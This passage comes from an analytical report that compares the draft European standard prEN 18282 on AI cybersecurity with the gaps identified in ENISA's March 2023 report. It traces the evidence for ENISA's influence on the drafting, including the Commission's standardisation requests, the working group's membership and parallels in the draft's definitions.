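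Continuous learning makes the problem harder. If a system retrains on data it collects in use, attackers can keep trying to poison it, because checking that data in real time is very difficult. Bezombes and colleagues concluded that a high-risk system of this kind would need continuous checks of its data, performance and risks, and that methods for these checks were still being researched.

No heading in the draft mentions continuous learning. The closest is clause 11.2, on life cycle triggers, which presumably covers the events after which a provider must test again. Such triggers would suit a road-sign recogniser that its maker updates every few months, but it is harder to say what should trigger a new test for one that changes a little every day.

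### Competence of assessors

Bezombes and colleagues found no standards that adequately covered the skills needed to audit, test and certify AI systems, or to audit how companies manage AI. They warned that incompetent assessors could reach wrong conclusions and distort the market.

ISO's *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025), numbered ISO/IEC 42006, now covers the part on company management. It is for bodies that certify organisations under ISO/IEC 42001, and about three of its pages are on specific technical competence. It does not solve the problem ENISA found with general security standards, because an auditor may be well qualified to judge how a company manages AI but unable to test whether its model resists evasion.

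Standards still largely don't cover the skills needed to assess the systems themselves. The draft has no heading on these skills. A companion draft, prEN 18285, sets out procedures for conformity assessment, but DIN says it is intended for providers. ISO/IEC 42007, on how to develop assessment schemes for AI systems, was still in preparation in July 2026.

For most uses in Annex III of the AI Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, providers assess their own systems. The missing standard therefore affects them as well as outside assessors. A small software company, for example, has no agreed description of the skills its staff need to judge whether a model is secure.

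### Coordination with other standards and laws

Bezombes and colleagues recommended closer links between technical committees on AI and those on cybersecurity, which might otherwise write separate requirements for shared subjects such as robustness. CEN-CENELEC gave the draft to a cybersecurity working group within their AI committee, which should reduce this risk.

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a second European text, went to enquiry in September 2025, about eight months before prEN 18282. The titles suggest considerable overlap but do not show whether the requirements conflict. A developer may have to compare the two clause by clause.

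The final recommendation was to keep the AI Act consistent with other EU cybersecurity laws. Under the 2021 proposal, a certificate issued under the Cybersecurity Act could already give a presumption of conformity with the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. These certificates have three levels of assurance (basic, substantial and high), but Bezombes and colleagues pointed out that nobody had decided how the levels would apply to high-risk AI.

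Article 42(2) of the final AI Act keeps the presumption for requirements that the certificate covers, but does not set a level. The presumption would be most useful with a certification scheme designed for AI. ENISA was examining the need for one in 2023, according to its *Mind the Gap in Standardisation of Cybersecurity for Artificial Intelligence*.

The connection with the Cyber Resilience Act is clearer, because Article 42(3) now states when compliance with that law also counts under the AI Act. A standard cannot change rules made by legislators, so CEN-CENELEC could only align the draft's terms with the other laws, as they did with the definition of cybersecurity risk.

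### The gaps and the draft's answers

The numbers in brackets are those of the recommendations in ENISA's March 2023 report.

| Gap | The draft's answer | Basis for the comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared terms and attack taxonomy (1) | Clause 3 defines the main attacks, with some overlaps | Text | Partly met |
| Guidance on using software standards for AI (2) | Annex B, one page of recommendations | Headings | Partly met |
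| Continuous learning (2) | Clause 11.2, on when to test | Heading | Partly met at most |
| Metrics and testing (3) | Clause 11, with acceptance criteria in 11.9 | Scope and headings | Partly met |
| Traceability of data and components (3) | Annex D and clause 6.3, on assets | Headings | Partly met at most |
| Links between AI and cybersecurity committees (4) | A cybersecurity working group within the AI committee | Foreword | Partly met |
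| System-specific analysis (5) | Clauses 6 to 9 | Introduction and headings | Met, but sector standards left to others |
| Immature defences (6) | Principle 3, on justified alternatives | Text | Partly met |
| Competence of assessors (7) | None | Headings | Left to others |
| Coherence with other EU laws (8) | A definition of risk adapted from the Cyber Resilience Act | Text | Left to others |

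## How the draft was written and the evidence for ENISA's influence

CEN-CENELEC began full work on the draft in November 2024, more than a year after ENISA published the last of its three reports, so the drafters could have used all of them. But the Commission had asked for many of the same things, ISO and IEC were already preparing guidance on AI security, and at least one expert worked on both ENISA's March 2023 report and the draft.

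### The Commission's request

The annex to ENISA's March 2023 report lists the standards that JTC 21, the joint CEN-CENELEC committee on AI, was planning for the AI Act. According to Bezombes and colleagues, the committee intended to write two new European standards and rely on ISO and IEC for the rest. One was about risk management. The other, on "AI trustworthiness characterisation", would have covered cybersecurity along with accuracy, robustness and other qualities. The list included no European standard for AI cybersecurity alone.

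The European Commission had already proposed a standard on AI cybersecurity in a standardisation request, the formal document in which it asks standards bodies to write standards for an EU law. Its *Draft standardisation request to the European Standardisation Organisations* (2022), dated 5 December, lists cybersecurity as the eighth of ten items. The Commission adopted the request in May 2023 and replaced it in June 2025 to match the final AI Act. CEN and CENELEC (2025) call the request M/593 and its amendment M/613.

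In the 2022 version, the European Commission asked for organisational and technical solutions against attacks on training data and models and attacks through the underlying ICT infrastructure. In the new version, *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), it asks for specifications that cover everything in Article 15(5) and take "due account" of the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements. The cybersecurity section no longer mentions infrastructure, which may have made it easier for CEN-CENELEC to leave conventional cybersecurity to other standards.

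Neither version names ENISA, but both give ETSI a role. In 2022 the Commission wanted CEN and CENELEC to consult ETSI about the cybersecurity standard, and in 2025 it told them to take ETSI's work into account where appropriate.

In the 2022 version, the Commission also asked for several things that ENISA recommended three months later: a common set of terms, testing procedures, verifiable criteria for compliance and attention to the proposed Cyber Resilience Act. It also asked for criteria for judging the competence of assessors, a subject on which ENISA later found no adequate standards. The Commission dropped those criteria from the 2025 version, which may be one reason why adequate standards are still lacking.

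The request is therefore the simpler explanation where the draft matches one of these recommendations. ENISA could still have influenced the request, because the Commission and its Joint Research Centre contributed to ENISA's March report. Ideas may have passed between them in either direction before the request or the report appeared.

### From preliminary work item to full project

The standard began as a preliminary work item, a stage at which a committee explores a subject before committing to a standard. Genorma, a catalogue of standards, lists the item's review as closing on 4 March 2024. The scope at that stage repeated the third sentence of Article 15(5) almost word for word and covered only technical solutions.

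The formal proposal for a full project, which the British standards body BSI published for comment as *Cybersecurity specifications for AI systems*, added organisational solutions, the system's life cycle and "objective criteria" for judging whether a solution works. All three additions probably came from the request or the AI Act. The request called for organisational solutions and verifiable criteria, and Article 15(1) requires systems to perform consistently throughout their life cycle. Apart from small spelling changes, the May 2026 draft has the same scope as this proposal.

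The proposal lists two documents as its basis, the Commission's request and the March 2024 text of the AI Act. The form also has a space for documents from organisations other than ISO and IEC. ENISA's reports would have belonged there if the project had been based on them, but the space is blank. Experts could still have consulted the reports.

Full work began on 5 November 2024, according to DIN's project page. The Commission's 2022 version of the request had set a deadline of 31 January 2025, less than three months later. The 2025 request moved the deadline to 31 August 2025, which CEN-CENELEC also missed. That request expires on 28 February 2027, nearly seven weeks after the planned publication date, so another long delay could force the Commission to extend the request.

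ENISA may also have influenced the draft indirectly, by influencing the law that the drafters worked from. Its 2021 guide covered model poisoning and confidentiality attacks, which legislators later added to the cybersecurity clause. But researchers had described both kinds of attack well before 2021, so legislators could have learned about them elsewhere.

### ENISA and the working group

Working Group 5 (WG 5) of JTC 21 wrote the draft. Its remit, according to iTeh Standards' *WG 5*, is to explore the specific needs of AI systems in cybersecurity standardisation and develop standards for them. The most direct evidence of ENISA's participation is a presentation on 8 May 2025 in which Sebastian Hallensleben, the chair of JTC 21, described WG 5 as working "in collaboration with ETSI, ENISA and CEN-CENELEC JTC13" (Hallensleben, 2025). JTC 13 is the CEN-CENELEC committee on cybersecurity and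 data protection.

"Collaboration" could range from writing clauses to receiving copies of them. On the same day, Cadzow (2025) said in *A view from ETSI TC SAI* that ETSI had "not been invited to address the AI Act Standardisation Request". Both statements can be true, because the Commission addressed the request only to CEN and CENELEC, and ETSI's experts could still have helped WG 5. But if ETSI could be listed as a collaborator without being invited to answer the request, ENISA's place on the same list is weak evidence of how much it contributed.

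Annegrit Seyerlein-Klug of the German company neurocat organises the work of WG 5 as its convenor. StandICT.eu's profile *Annegrit Seyerlein-Klug* lists JTC 13 and the ISO/IEC subcommittees on AI and on information security as the group's close collaborators, but not ENISA. The profile is brief, so the omission is only weak evidence against a substantial role for the agency.

ENISA also held a joint conference with the standards bodies in February 2021. In 2023, it announced that it was working with standards bodies, industry and member states to collect data on AI cybersecurity requirements. ENISA was partly gathering information in these contacts, so they do not show that it was advising the drafters.

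ENISA's Advisory Group, a panel of outside experts whose opinions do not bind the agency, published *On the role of ENISA in cybersecurity for AI* (Beltrán Pardo, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) in June 2025, while WG 5 was at work. The paper groups its recommendations mostly by the activities in ENISA's 2025–2027 work programme. Under markets and research, it advises ENISA to monitor standardisation developments that affect AI cybersecurity. It does not mention JTC 21 or the draft.

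The group also wanted ENISA to publish minimum security baselines for AI systems, ideally derived from the work of standards bodies. ENISA would then use standards more than shape them. However, the opinion is about what ENISA should do in future, and ENISA's staff may already have been doing more on standards than the group described.

The AI Act gives ENISA a formal way to influence standards through a seat on the advisory forum, a body of stakeholders that the Commission consults on standardisation requests. The forum did not exist when the Commission adopted the June 2025 request. CEN and CENELEC also have seats on the forum. *The risk of unreliable standards*, an article on cybersecurity and the Act, asks whether this gives them too much influence, since they advise on requests that they then receive.

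ENISA has since invited experts to join a working group on standardisation, which will help it write reports on standards and look for gaps and overlaps. According to ENISA, the call for experts closed on 3 December 2025. The draft went to enquiry five months later, so the group probably came too late to have much effect on it.

The standards bodies also want to limit ENISA's role in certification schemes. In January 2026 the Commission proposed a revision of the Cybersecurity Act. CADE's *European standards bodies push to keep cybersecurity certification tied to EU standards* reports that CEN and CENELEC supported the reform but warned against using ENISA's own technical specifications beyond exceptional cases. This disagreement does not show how WG 5 treated ENISA's reports.

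### The authors of the March 2023 report

Patrick Bezombes is the strongest personal link between ENISA and the draft. Bezombes is an author of ENISA's March 2023 report, and the StandICT.eu catalogue entry for the draft lists Bezombes among the "involved fellows", experts who receive EU funding for work on standards. The entry gives Bezombes's role as convenor, but this may refer to another group. In February 2024, Bezombes was vice-chair of JTC 21 and convenor of WG 1, its strategic advisory group (CEN-CENELEC JTC 21, 2024).

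Bezombes, who knew ENISA's findings in detail, was therefore in a position to bring them to the drafters. But Bezombes had worked for the standards bodies first, and spoke at the February 2021 conference as co-chair of CEN-CENELEC's focus group on AI. Bezombes was already vice-chair of JTC 21 when giving the talk *European standardization in support of the European Artificial Intelligence regulation* in October 2022 (Bezombes, 2022), five months before ENISA published its report.

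The 2021 talk suggests that some ideas went from the standards bodies to ENISA. Bezombes (2021) listed "Securing AI and data", followed by a question mark, among the subjects for a future committee on AI. Bezombes also warned that work on AI standards was fragmented and overlapping, and that certification would need highly competent outside bodies. Both concerns reappear in ENISA's March 2023 report. If the draft reflects them too, Bezombes or other members of JTC 21 could have raised them without ENISA's help.

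Scott Cadzow, another of the report's authors, was chair of ETSI's committee on securing AI by May 2025. It is unclear whether he held a post there in March 2023, or whether the third author, S. Brunessaux, held one in any standards body.

ETSI was also connected to the report through ENISA's expert group on AI, which gave feedback on it. When the group began work, ETSI was one of its seven observers, according to Digital Watch's *ENISA launches working group on AI cybersecurity*.

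### Credits and parallels in the text

CEN-CENELEC credit all thirteen definitions in the draft's first group to EU law: eleven to the AI Act, one to the Cyber Resilience Act and one to the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. In the second group, several general security terms come from ISO/IEC 27000, and the definition of data poisoning comes from a draft of ISO/IEC 27090, which covers security threats to AI systems.

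None of the definitions that are free to read cites ENISA. However, those of model evasion, confidentiality attacks and prompt injection cite no source, so the drafters may have written these themselves or adapted them from a document they did not name.

Some similarities with ENISA's wording are too common to count as evidence. ENISA and CEN-CENELEC both describe adversarial examples as small changes to an input that have a large effect, and both list the same three attacks on confidentiality, but any expert in the field would probably do the same. However, CEN-CENELEC use the AI Act's term "confidentiality attacks" instead of ENISA's less common "oracle" attacks.

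The entry on data poisoning contains two closer parallels. The first is the synonym "causative attack", which also occurs in ENISA's work, but researchers had used the term for years before ENISA did. The synonym was also probably already in the text of ISO/IEC 27090, which CEN-CENELEC adapted for this entry. They record their changes to that text in the entry's source line and do not list the synonym as an addition, although they do record an added synonym in the entry on cybersecurity incidents.

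The second parallel, a note linking data poisoning to "data manipulation", is better evidence of ENISA's influence because CEN-CENELEC added the note themselves. ENISA had recommended explaining this link. The link is also unusual enough that two groups of experts would be less likely to make it independently, and Bezombes had a connection to both texts.

The way CEN-CENELEC make the link is evidence that they didn't borrow it from ENISA. ENISA had quality assurance standards in mind, but the draft refers to ISO/IEC 19761, which is about measuring the size of software. The drafters may have found it by searching for related terms in ISO's online database, which they recommend to readers at the start of the definitions. But an expert who remembered ENISA's recommendation and not its reasoning could also have written the note.

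Parallels like these cannot prove that the drafters borrowed from ENISA, because both texts could have drawn on the same research, international standards or people. A record of WG 5's discussions, or a comment from ENISA that led to a change in the draft, would be much stronger evidence.

The bibliography could also help, but it starts on page 55, in the part of the draft that is available only for purchase. The numbered references in the definitions show that its first four entries are ISO/IEC documents. If one of ENISA's reports is further down the list, the drafters at least knew about it. A citation in a clause would be more informative, because it would link the report to a particular requirement.

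### Other possible sources

ISO/IEC 27090 is the best-supported source for the draft, since CEN-CENELEC say that they took a definition from it. It is meant to explain the consequences of security threats throughout an AI system's life and how to detect and mitigate them, which is close to the subject of the draft's clauses 7 to 10. It was already being prepared in March 2023, when ENISA listed it but considered it too early to judge its impact. The one credited definition does not show how much else CEN-CENELEC used, but comparing the full texts could, especially for the measures in clause 10.

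The Commission's Joint Research Centre published a report on the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement in 2023. It argued that providers need to assess the security risks of the whole system, and that current techniques can protect AI models only to a limited extent. The draft reflects the first point in its clauses on risk and the second in principle 3, which covers techniques that are not reasonably attainable. The centre had also contributed to ENISA's March report, so an idea that all three texts share could have come from either organisation.

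The OWASP AI Exchange, an open project in which security specialists collect guidance on threats to AI, claims to have contributed to the standard. The freely available text of the draft does not mention the project or credit it with a definition, so it does not confirm the claim. The lack of a credit does not disprove the claim either, for the same reason that it does not rule out a contribution from ENISA.

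ETSI has a stronger formal claim to influence than ENISA or OWASP, because the Commission told CEN and CENELEC to take ETSI's work into account. ETSI has also published its own European standard on AI cybersecurity, EN 304 223, according to Digital Watch's *New ETSI standard defines cybersecurity rules for AI systems*. That standard grew out of an April 2025 technical specification, which drew on a code of practice the UK developed.

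ETSI (2025), however, divided the 13 principles in its specification into 72 more detailed ones across five phases of a system's life. CEN-CENELEC may have taken individual measures from ETSI, but the structure of clause 10 comes from Article 15(5).
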